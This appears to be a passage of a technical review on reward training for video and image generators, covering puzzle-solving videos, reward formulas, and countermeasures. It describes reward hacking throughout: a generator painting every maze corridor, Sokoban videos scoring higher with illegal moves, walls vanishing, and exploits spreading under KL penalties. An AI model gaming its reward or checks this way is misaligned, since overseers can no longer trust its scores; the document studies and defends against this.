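On Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark of filmed physical experiments, the original model scored 34.8, which rose to 37.6 after fine-tuning and 48.3 after reward training. Seedance 2.0 scored 39.1 and Sora 2 scored 26.5. Because the reward contains the benchmark's own measures, Hu and colleagues also used a judge, a vision-language model that had no part in the training. The score it gave rose from 31.7 to 42.3 and then to 61.4, so the improvement extended beyond the measures in the reward. The benchmark's score for matching individual pixels fell slightly during reward training, from 35.6 to 34.5, although the reward also penalised pixel error.

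## Mazes, path puzzles and Sokoban solved as video

In a board game, a short program can tell whether a move is legal once it knows where every piece is, whereas scoring a falling ball requires estimating its position and comparing it with a curve or a reference video. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video generator on three such games with a method called VideoRLVR. The generator receives a picture of an unsolved puzzle and a written instruction, and has to produce a video of the solution. Ordinary search programs already solve these puzzles, but the games test whether a generator can obey exact rules over many frames. Programmers can write every rule as code, so the result depends on which rules the code checks.

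### Three games and how a program reads them

In Maze, the video must show an unbroken path drawn from a start marker to a goal marker without crossing a wall. In FlowFree, the player joins each pair of coloured dots on a grid with a path of the same colour, and the paths must fill the grid without crossing. In Sokoban, a character pushes boxes around a small room onto marked target squares. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so the puzzle is lost if a box ends up in a corner that isn't a target.

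A program generated 10,000 training puzzles and 1,000 test puzzles for each game, all with known solutions. For each maze, it found the shortest path. For FlowFree, it drew one path through every cell, cut that path into pieces, and kept only the two ends of each piece as dots. For Sokoban, it searched all positions reachable in one move, then two, and so on, and discarded any level it couldn't solve within a set limit. It turned each solution into an 81-frame video and stored the layout for later checks.

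A program can easily recover the board state from a generated video because the drawings are plain and the layout is known. In a maze, it takes the pixels that differ between the first and last frames as the path. On a FlowFree board, it averages the colour inside each cell of the last frame. In Sokoban, it tracks the character and the boxes through the video and records a list of moves (up, down, left or right).

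### Partial credit, and why the maze reward multiplies

Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the open video model Wan2.2 on the solution videos with its ordinary loss. After five passes through the data, it solved 66.1% of the test mazes but only 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles and 2.9% of the Sokoban puzzles. They then trained it with GRPO, using groups of 16 videos of the same puzzle and a KL penalty.

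Zhu and colleagues trained a generator for 1,000 steps with a reward for full solutions only. Success rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree. With a 2.4% chance of success per video, 68% of groups of 16 videos would contain no solution, and the generator would learn nothing from those groups. The real share is probably higher, because the successes cluster on easy puzzles.

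Their main rewards therefore give partial credit:

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{maze}}&=R_{\text{path}}\times R_{\text{walls}}\\
R_{\text{FlowFree}}&=0.15\,R_{\text{valid}}+0.35\,R_{\text{dots}}+0.30\,R_{\text{joined}}+0.20\,R_{\text{filled}}\\
R_{\text{Sokoban}}&=0.5\,R_{\text{boxes}}+0.5\,R_{\text{legal}}
\end{aligned}
$$

For a maze, $R_{\text{path}}$ measures how well the path connects the start to the goal, and $R_{\text{walls}}$ falls when the path crosses walls. The FlowFree terms measure whether valid paths run from dot to dot, whether the original dots remain, whether the cells of each colour form one connected region, and how much of the grid the paths fill. For Sokoban, $R_{\text{boxes}}$ measures how many boxes end on targets, and $R_{\text{legal}}$ is the share of moves that obey the rules.

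The largest weight in the FlowFree reward, 0.35, is for keeping the original dots, so a video in which nothing is drawn gets all of it. This does little harm under GRPO, because any reward that all the videos in a group share cancels out.

Zhu and colleagues multiply the two parts of the maze reward because, they say, this separates good videos from bad ones more sharply than adding would. That can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group and so removes any uniform stretching of the scores. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two parts, each between 0 and 1, shows what multiplication changes:

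$$ab=(a+b-1)+(1-a)(1-b)$$

If a video falls short on only one part, the last term is zero and the product is the sum minus 1. A group of such videos therefore gets exactly the same advantages whether the reward is the product or the sum. The advantages differ when videos fall short on both parts. Suppose one video draws a straight line to the goal through every wall ($a=1$, $b=0$), and another gets halfway and clips some walls ($a=b=0.5$). Both have a sum of 1, but their products are 0 and 0.25. Multiplying gives no reward to a video that gives up one rule completely to satisfy the other.

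The maze reward still has a loophole, because neither part requires a single path. When Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the generator soon produced a video that painted all the corridors. The paint connected the start to the goal, crossed no wall and earned the maximum reward.

### What reward training changed

| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes | 66.1% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
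| Fine-tuned, 10 passes | 69.0% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes, then reward | 72.2% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

Five more passes of ordinary training helped a little on mazes and not at all on the other games. One pass with the reward roughly tripled the success rate on FlowFree and doubled it on Sokoban, though more than nine in ten of those puzzles remained unsolved. The two methods didn't use equal computation, because reward training has to generate 16 videos for every puzzle. On mazes, partial credit did no better than the all-or-nothing reward, presumably because the generator already solved enough mazes that most groups of videos contained both successes and failures.

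Generating and learning from so many videos is slow. Zhu and colleagues saved time by adding randomness and computing gradients only in the first 10 of the 20 denoising steps, when the route takes shape. On mazes, this cut the time per training step by 40%, from 156 to 93.5 seconds, and barely changed the success rate (72.2%, compared with 72.3% when they trained on all 20 steps).

### Illegal moves that pay

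The Sokoban reward gives equal weight to the final position and to legal play, which sounds reasonable. Take a puzzle with two boxes. In one video, both boxes end on their targets, but 40% of the moves are illegal, for instance because a box slides without a push. In another, every move is legal, but only one box reaches a target. Their rewards are:

$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6=0.80\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$$

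If both videos are in the same group, GRPO favours the one with illegal moves. More generally, a video that solves the puzzle with a share $p$ of its moves illegal scores $1-p/2$, while a legal video with a share $b$ of the boxes in place scores $(1+b)/2$. The video with illegal moves therefore scores higher whenever $p<1-b$.

A single illegal move offers an even better trade-off. In a video of 20 moves, it lowers the reward by 0.025 but adds 0.25 if it makes the second box jump onto its target.

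In the first example, multiplying the two parts would still put the cheating video ahead, 0.60 to 0.50. To reverse the order, the legality score itself has to drop steeply at the first violation. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, with a separate scoring program for each of 100 visual puzzles. The program adds up weighted checks for loose criteria but multiplies the checks for hard constraints such as walls, so one violation sharply reduces the total. If a single illegal move cut the legality factor to 0.2, the cheating video would score at most 0.2 and the legal one 0.5. But if nearly every video contains an illegal move, nearly every score is low, and training has the same problem as with an all-or-nothing reward.

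### Walls that change or vanish

A video generator redraws the maze in every frame, so a wall can disappear just before the path reaches it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, added a term against this to their reward. They trained the same Wan2.2 model on Sokoban, three kinds of maze and fields of traps, in which an object travels to a goal. A tracker follows the object, and the program compares its path with the shortest solution:

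$$R=0.3\,R_{\text{exact}}+0.5\,R_{\text{precision}}+0.2\,R_{\text{fidelity}}$$

$R_{\text{exact}}$ is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{precision}}$ is the share of the solution completed before the first mistake, so an error at the seventh of ten steps gives 0.6 even if the object finds its way back. The fidelity term compares the background in $M$ sampled frames with the background in the first frame:

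$$R_{\text{fidelity}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(1-\frac{\text{background pixels in frame } m \text{ that changed}}{\text{background pixels compared in frame } m}\right)$$

A pixel counts as changed if the difference exceeds a threshold.

With these weights, the term can hardly deter the generator from removing a wall. If the wall covers 1% of the background, removing it for the entire video lowers the reward by 0.002, while one more correct step on a 20-step path raises it by 0.025. The path scores protect better against this, because a shortcut through the gap doesn't match the solution of the original maze.

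| Puzzle | Exact path: fine-tuned | Exact path: then reward | Fidelity: fine-tuned | Fidelity: then reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular maze | 33.3% | 61.1% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Irregular maze | 56.9% | 47.9% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| 3D maze | 65.3% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Traps | 38.9% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 94.1% | 73.0% |

Reward training improved the route but didn't make the object more likely to reach the goal. On regular mazes, the object reached the goal in 76.4% of videos before training and 75.0% after. Results on irregular mazes got worse, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. The gains also depended on how the puzzle looked. With unfamiliar textures, the rate of exact paths fell to 79.2% on 3D mazes and to zero on the trap fields.

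On Sokoban, fidelity dropped by 21 points even though the reward included it. This could have happened because gains in the other terms outweighed the loss. Based on the table, the exact-path term gained about 0.08 and the fidelity term lost 0.04. Precision also gained 0.01, so the total reward still rose. Liu and colleagues say the drop needs further investigation. They did not report a run without the fidelity term, so its contribution on the other puzzles is unknown.

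They also tested the exact-path term alone, which reached 58.3% on regular mazes, close to the graded reward's 61.1%. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result for mazes. When they skipped fine-tuning and applied the reward to the original model, the model found no exact paths.

### Code or a model as the judge

Liu and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as the evaluator. The share of exact paths on regular mazes fell to 11.1%, a third of what it was before reward training. The evaluator gave a full score to a video with obvious glitches and described it as free of artifacts.

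That judge was a small model from an older generation. Xu and colleagues used a newer one with 27 billion weights and compared it with their scoring programs in two otherwise identical training runs. Their benchmark gives scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The generator started at 0.470, and further supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.503. Training with the model judge reached 0.508, and training with the scoring programs reached 0.548. The same programs graded the test, which favours the generator trained on them. They are still reasonably good graders, since they matched just over 60% of human votes on which of two videos was better, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5. The ceiling is about 77% because people disagree with one another. The programs also returned the same score every time, whereas six model judges gave different scores to 55% to 93% of the videos when rerun.

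The way the generator explores turned out to matter as much as the judge. A group is informative only if its videos make different decisions, such as turning left or right at a junction. With the random sampler of Flow-GRPO, low noise mostly changed the appearance of the video, and high noise ruined the picture. Xu and colleagues switched to a sampler that swaps part of the predicted noise $\hat\epsilon$ for fresh noise $z$ at each step:

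$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)\hat\epsilon+\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\right)z$$

The squares of the two weights always add up to 1, so raising $\eta$ makes decisions more varied without increasing the overall strength of the noise. With the older sampler, the scoring programs raised the benchmark score only to 0.504, slightly below the score reached using the model judge with the new sampler.

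### The last frame and the steps before it

A generator can reach a correct final picture by an impossible route even if nobody has trained it on a reward. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 on 50 tasks in which the steps matter, such as tracing a path. Veo solved 66% and Sora 70% when judged by the last frame, but only 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. Li and colleagues call the difference outcome-hacking, though neither generator had been optimising that test's score.

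The full benchmark counts a video as correct if at least one sampled frame shows the goal and every sampled frame obeys the constraints. Veo's score fell from 28.2% to 15.4% when the sampling rate rose from one frame every two seconds to two frames per second, because sparser sampling can miss brief violations.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to VideoRLVR's success rates in *ViDecide*. They point out that its tests check only the last frame of Maze and FlowFree videos and accept a Sokoban video in which up to half of the moves are illegal. The Sokoban test would therefore pass the solved video with 40% illegal moves and fail the legal one with half the boxes in place.

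Zhang and colleagues instead count a video as solved only if it ends in the goal state and every change along the way is legal. Their programs read every frame. In FlowFree, a newly painted cell must continue the current path or start a new one at a dot, and paint may never vanish or change colour. In Sokoban, no box or character may appear or disappear, and each change must be a legal step or push. A coding agent wrote these programs and revised them until they accepted every reference video. That test detects rules that are too strict but not rules that are too loose, so the researchers also compared the programs' results on generated videos with human judgements. The two matched on more than 95% of 140 videos of robot tasks.

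They then fine-tuned Wan2.2 to produce Sokoban videos in three ways. The first generates all frames at once, as most video generators do. The other two generate the frames in order, in segments of 32 or 4.

| Sokoban generator | Ends with the puzzle solved | Also obeys every rule |
|---|---|---|
| All frames at once | 98.2% | 50.8% |
| 32 frames at a time | 84.5% | 75.0% |
| 4 frames at a time | 83.5% | 83.0% |

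The two criteria ranked the generators in opposite orders, and the generator that scored best on the last frame broke the rules most often. In the videos made all at once, boxes vanished and reappeared, objects jumped across the board, and sometimes there were two characters.

Even 50.8% is far above the 6.1% that Zhu and colleagues reached on Sokoban after reward training, with the same base model and a looser test. All of Zhang and colleagues' generators exceeded 98% on Maze, so the team left that game out of its main comparison. Zhang and colleagues had redrawn the puzzles and used a different training schedule, and such choices may have mattered more than the reward. The drawing may explain part of the gap because Wan2.2 compresses four frames into one latent frame. Zhu and colleagues showed one Sokoban move per frame, so each latent frame had to hold four moves, while Zhang and colleagues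 spread each move over four frames.

### Three separate gains

ViDecide combines step-by-step generation, a different mix of noise levels in training (described by "shift" in the table), and corrective fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested it on FlowFree, Sokoban, six planning puzzles such as sliding tiles, and simulated robot arms that rearrange blocks.

| Generator | FlowFree | Sokoban | Planning puzzles | Robot blocks |
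|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, shift 10 | 1.1% | 50.8% | 22.3% | 42.6% |
| Step by step, shift 1 | 46.8% | 68.4% | 44.0% | 2.6% |
| Step by step, shift 5 | 73.5% | 79.6% | 70.3% | 33.3% |
| Step by step, shift 10 | 77.9% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 73.9% |
| Then corrective fine-tuning | 84.4% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

Step-by-step generation produced the largest gain, an average of 48 points at the same shift. Each new segment depends on the finished ones before it, so the generator continues from a definite position. It learns to draw a red border around the frame when it has finished, so longer solutions can take more frames. An earlier method that starts frame by frame and then refines all frames together reached 68.1% on FlowFree and 75.7% on Sokoban, so generating the moves in order accounts for much of the gain.

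The noise schedule changes which exercises the network practises. If $t'$ is a noise level drawn from the usual mix, training uses:

$$t=\frac{s\,t'}{1+(s-1)\,t'}$$

A shift $s$ of 1 leaves the noise level unchanged, while a shift of 10 raises a noise level of 0.5 to 0.91. At low noise, the next board position is already visible and the network only has to remove the remaining noise, whereas at high noise it has to infer the next move from the earlier frames. Wan2.2 uses a shift of 5 by default. Raising it to 10 added only 3 to 5 points on the puzzles but 41 on the robot videos, which contain far more visual detail. Fan and colleagues had improved their bicycle drawings in a similar way.

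Corrective fine-tuning starts from the generator's own mistakes:

1. The generator attempts each training puzzle twice, and the checking program finds the first error in every failed video.
2. The generator goes back to a point shortly before the error and makes four new continuations. The program keeps those that solve the puzzle.
3. The program finds the first segment in which the successful continuation differs from the failed one.
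4. Training takes the starting noise that produced the bad segment and teaches the network to turn it into the good one.

In Sokoban, the first error may be a legal move, such as pushing a box into a corner, so an exact solver looks for the first position from which the puzzle can't be solved.

### Rewards against corrections

Zhang and colleagues compared corrective fine-tuning with other ways of further training the same generator for the same number of updates. Flow-GRPO is a policy-gradient method. DiffusionNFT also learns from successes and failures, but uses a regression loss. The last column shows results on 500 harder Sokoban puzzles.

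| Further training | FlowFree | Sokoban | Planning puzzles | Robot blocks | Hard Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 73.9% | 50.0% |
| More solution videos | 75.5% | 85.5% | 74.2% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| Flow-GRPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 45.4% |
| DiffusionNFT | 79.5% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 45.6% |
| Its own successful videos | 83.2% | 90.1% | 79.8% | 77.9% | 61.6% |
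| Corrective fine-tuning | 84.4% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

Flow-GRPO lowered the success rate on every set. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to giving each video a single reward, which penalises dozens of good moves along with the one bad one. But the result doesn't test VideoRLVR's recipe, because the reward was all-or-nothing and each group had only four videos instead of 16. Zhu and colleagues had found that groups of four or fewer gave unreliable comparisons. With a generator that succeeds 83% of the time, about 47% of groups of four would contain only successes and provide no training signal, compared with 5% of groups of 16.

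Training on the generator's own successful videos is also reward-based, since the checking program selects them. On the four ordinary test sets, it came within 2.4 points of corrective fine-tuning, which was clearly better only on hard Sokoban. Most of that advantage comes from the corrected continuations themselves, because training on them with fresh noise reached 73.8%, and reusing the noise behind each failure raised this to 78.2%.

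Training on corrections from an exact solver reduced the success rate on FlowFree from 77.9% to 48.2%, even though the solver covered 2.8 times as many FlowFree puzzles as the generator did. On Sokoban, the solver's corrections raised the success rate to 86.9%, less than the 90.8% reached with the generator's own corrections. Zhang and colleagues think the solver's videos are too unlike anything the generator would produce, so learning them disturbs its other abilities.

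The trained generator also solved larger puzzles than those it was trained on. On Sokoban puzzles with four boxes, one more than the training maximum, it solved 51% before corrective fine-tuning and 74% after. The generator that makes all frames at once solved none. A language model is still much better at finding the moves. Claude Opus 5.5, which answered in text, solved all 50 puzzles in a sample from each game's ordinary test set, compared with 82% on FlowFree and 90% on Sokoban for ViDecide. The video generator also has to draw every position correctly.

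On the robot videos, corrective fine-tuning on the model's own output reduced the share of videos whose first error was a broken rule from 7.7% to 4.9%, but raised the share whose first error was a visual defect in the arm or the blocks from 10.7% to 13.0%. On new layouts and longer plans, the share with visual defects first rose from 20.7% to 32.0%, and the success rate fell from 26.7% to 21.3%.

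## What training does to an imperfect evaluator, and which countermeasures have been tested

The vanishing objects and the numbers painted above the turtles both earned high rewards because of faults in an evaluator, and reward training then made both errors common. The same faults would have done less harm in a filter.

### What a filter lets through

Suppose 300 of 1,000 samples break a rule, and the evaluator accepts 95% of the valid samples and 10% of the invalid ones. It accepts 665 valid samples and 30 invalid ones, so 4.3% of the accepted samples break the rule. That share depends on how often the generator breaks the rule. If 900 of the 1,000 samples were invalid, the same evaluator would accept 95 valid and 90 invalid samples.

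Keeping only the highest-scoring sample in a batch is riskier than keeping every sample that passes. If one sample in 1,000 breaks the rule but outscores every valid sample, choosing the best of 16 selects a rule-breaking sample 1.6% of the time. The rate rises to 9.5% with batches of 100 and 63% with batches of 1,000.

When the evaluator only passes or fails samples, reward training with a KL penalty gives almost the same result as the ordinary filter. With a reward of 1 for passing and a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2, the optimum in the first example breaks the rule in 4.6% of its samples. As the penalty weakens, the rate approaches the filter's 4.3%, because the ratio of false to correct passes doesn't change. The serious danger comes from violations that score higher than valid samples.

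### A rare violation with a higher score

Reward designers can easily overlook such violations. In Sokoban, for example, a reward can score a solution with illegal moves above legal but unfinished play. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that such errors should generally be expected, because a score compresses many properties into one number and so can't separate all the outputs that people would judge differently.

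The formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which multiplies each sample's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows how far such a violation can spread. Suppose 70% of the reference model's samples are valid and score 1, and 29.9% are ordinary violations and score 0. The remaining one in 1,000 is an exploit, a violation that scores 1.5. At the optimum, the ratio of exploits to valid samples is:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.7}\;e^{(1.5-1)/\beta}$$

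| β | Average score | Exploits | All violations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.1% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.2 | 1.01 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.37 nats |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 1.04 nats |
| 0.05 | 1.48 | 97% | 97% | 6.57 nats |

The average score rises all the way down the table, while the violation rate first falls to 2.0% and then climbs to 97%. Developers who watched only the score would see steady improvement. Exploits overtake valid samples when the ratio reaches 1, which happens at:

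$$\beta=\frac{1.5-1}{\ln(0.7/0.001)}\approx0.076$$

Rarity gives little protection against an exploit because it enters this formula through a logarithm. An exploit that appeared once in a million samples would still overtake valid ones at a $\beta$ of 0.037. The size of the extra score matters more. With a score of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the threshold would drop to 0.015, and with a score of exactly 1 the exploit would never overtake valid samples. Capping the reward at the score of a good valid sample is therefore an easy precaution, but it only works if valid samples reliably reach the cap.

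These figures describe the optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of it. A policy gradient can reinforce an exploit only if it appears in training, and this one would appear about 100 times in a run that generates 100,000 pictures.

### Drift as a warning sign

The last column of the table suggests a diagnostic. Let $v$ be the violation rate of the reference model $p$, and let $p_{\text{valid}}$ be that model with every violation removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up by $1/(1-v)$. For any generator $q$ that produces only valid samples:

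$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{valid}}(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{valid}}(x)}{p(x)}\right]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{valid}})-\ln(1-v)$$

Removing every violation therefore requires a divergence of $-\ln(1-v)$, where $v$ is the original violation rate. Any divergence beyond that measures how far the generator has moved from a perfectly filtered version of the original. For a violation rate of 30%, the minimum is 0.36 nats. The optimum at $\beta=0.2$ has almost exactly this divergence, while the optimum at $\beta=0.05$ has 18 times as much. A divergence far above the minimum is a good reason to inspect the samples.

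A divergence above the minimum needed to eliminate violations doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because harmless changes also count. If a picture consisted of 16,384 independent Gaussian values and training shifted each by 1% of its standard deviation, nobody would see the difference, but the divergence would be 0.82 nats. The minimum also has to be calculated separately for each prompt. If the generator never fails on half the prompts and fails 60% of the time on the rest, the average minimum is 0.46 nats, whereas the overall violation rate of 30% would give 0.36. For a prompt on which the original model never succeeds, there is no finite minimum.

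Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the usual measure, which sums divergence over the denoising steps, is only an upper bound on the divergence between finished pictures. If two generators produced the same pictures by different routes from the noise, the sum would still be positive.

A small divergence from the original generator doesn't guarantee safety either. At $\beta=0.2$, exploits are 17 times as common as before training, yet the divergence exceeds the minimum by less than 0.01 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some generators can then earn an arbitrarily high reward without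 being any more useful than the original. Suppose one sample in a million scores 10,000 by mistake. Moving 1% of the output onto it adds 100 to the average score, at a divergence of only 0.08 nats. Kwa and his co-authors found no sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. A score limited to values between 0 and 1 can't have heavy-tailed errors, but an unbounded hand-designed score might.

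### Four rewards that miss the same defects

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that builds a picture from a sequence of tokens instead of by diffusion, with four rewards and looked for faults that appeared with all four. The rewards were HPS, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer; Grounding DINO, an object detector; ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight scores.

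Each reward mainly raised the scores most similar to it. Training on the detector or on ORM raised both the detector and ORM scores but lowered predicted preference, aesthetics and technical quality, and it led to plain scenes with the objects in the centre. Training on HPS raised aesthetics but lowered the match with the prompt and led to garish, oversaturated colours. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours were still oversaturated.

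All four versions also produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures to find out why the rewards didn't prevent this. The pictures in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged that one had such defects and the other didn't. A useful evaluator should give the picture without defects the higher score.

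| Evaluator | Clean picture higher | Tie | Defective picture higher | Accuracy (a tie counts half) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
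| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, because a deformed racket is often still recognisable as a racket. In the 59 pairs where its scores differed, the clean picture scored higher 46 times. The detector therefore misses most of these defects, whereas the aesthetic score was higher for the defective picture in 58% of pairs. Under a policy gradient that compares pictures with one another, a tie does not train the generator to avoid the defect.

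The malformed objects that Hong and colleagues call a universal form of reward hacking seem to be an existing weakness that the rewards didn't fix, at least in the 1-billion-weight version of Janus-Pro. On WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, GPT-4o rated the pictures from all four trained versions of this model as more realistic than the original's. On another benchmark, a score for faithfulness to reality barely changed. The 7-billion-weight version gives clearer evidence of hacking, because training on HPS made its pictures less realistic and a worse match for the prompt.

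ArtifactReward, the last row of the table, is the researchers' remedy. It prompts a ready-made vision-language model with the question of whether a picture contains unrealistic defects, and the reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A program improved the wording of the question and left the model's weights unchanged. It gave a language model examples that the current wording got wrong, collected suggested rewordings, and kept those that best separated about 200 labelled pictures. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The 80% accuracy may be somewhat overstated if the test pairs closely resemble the pictures used to tune the question.

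Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of the four configurations and to T2I-R1, an earlier recipe with several rewards. Each cell below gives the WISE score without ArtifactReward, then with it.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
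| Detector | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.65 | 0.67 → 0.60 |

Realism improved in all ten comparisons, and the match with the prompt improved slightly in nine. The main drawback was that aesthetics fell in seven. The researchers attribute this to less exaggerated colour, so part of the drop may be a correction. On a third benchmark, the overall score of the larger model trained on HPS and the detector didn't improve.

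ArtifactReward is a better safeguard than the rewards it supplements, but it still scored the defective picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and training can exploit such errors. All the benchmarks used trained models as judges, so it would be useful to know whether people also see fewer defects after a longer run.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

A KL penalty usually slows learning. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward for objects, counts and positions. They measured quality with HPSv3, a preference score not used in training, and diversity by how much pictures from the same prompt differed.

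| Training, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The ordinary penalty protected quality and diversity, but the model learned much less of the task in the same amount of training. Liu and colleagues had reached 95% with a penalty by training longer. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, applies the penalty to about 10% of the pictures, because they argue that it is only needed where the evaluator ranks a worse picture above a better one. To find these pictures, GARDO calculates the share of the batch that each picture outscores on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it outscores on two other measures. A picture that outscores 90% of the batch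 on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the other measures gets 0.65, which marks it as suspicious. GARDO also gives extra weight to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

A strong KL penalty can also limit genuine improvement. On prompts for ten objects, the original model got 1% right. After training on prompts for up to nine objects, it got 9% right with a strong KL penalty, 28% without a KL penalty, and 38% with GARDO.

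However, GARDO periodically replaces the reference model with the current generator, so total drift has no limit. In the invented exploit example, training to the optimum at $\beta=0.2$, resetting the reference model and training to the optimum again gives the same result as training once at $\beta=0.1$. After four such rounds, exploits make up 97% of the output. GARDO's selective penalty has to prevent this, which it can do only if the two other scores are low for the exploit. GARDO used an aesthetic score and ImageReward, and neither reliably indicated malformed objects in Hong and colleagues' test.

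Passaro and colleagues tackle the loss of variety more directly. They keep a KL-style penalty and add a reward that depends on the whole set of generated pictures. Their simplest version needs no extra perception model:

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\big[d(x,x')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[d(x,y)\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the latents of two pictures, $q$ is the current generator and $p$ is the reference model. A picture gets a higher reward if it is far from the generator's other pictures and close to the reference model's. The researchers also tested a version based on the Fréchet distance and one that rewards only variety. They compared generators at the same GenEval score, which is fairer than comparing them after the same number of steps.

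| At a GenEval score of 0.96 | Drift from the original (lower is closer) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (GenEval 0.63) | – | 0.302 |
| Best version with the KL-style penalty alone | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With the latent-distance reward | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With the Fréchet reward | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With the variety reward | 114.5 | 0.225 |

Strengthening the ordinary penalty could not match these results, because at higher settings the generator no longer reached 0.96 on every run. The extra rewards lengthened each training step by only 3 to 9%. Even the most varied version lost a quarter of the original model's diversity. Some drift from the original model is desirable here, since that model fails so many of the prompts.

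Like the KL penalty, these extra rewards give no protection against a false pass that the original model already produces often.

### Evaluators that resist small changes

When training follows the evaluator's gradient through the pixels, as in the falling-object experiments, it can make tiny changes that raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured this weakness by how much the reward drops after the most damaging small change to a picture. During one training run on HPS, larger drops correlated with lower scores from two other evaluators, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). The larger drops and lower scores could both result from longer training, so the correlations alone don't show that sensitivity to small changes causes the loss of quality.

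Their remedy is to train on the reward after the damaging change:

$$\tilde r(x)=r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla r$ points in the direction that raises the reward fastest, so a step of size $\rho$ in the opposite direction lowers it. A picture keeps a high reward only if its score stays high after that step. The method applies a similar change to the generator's weights and doesn't require retraining the evaluator.

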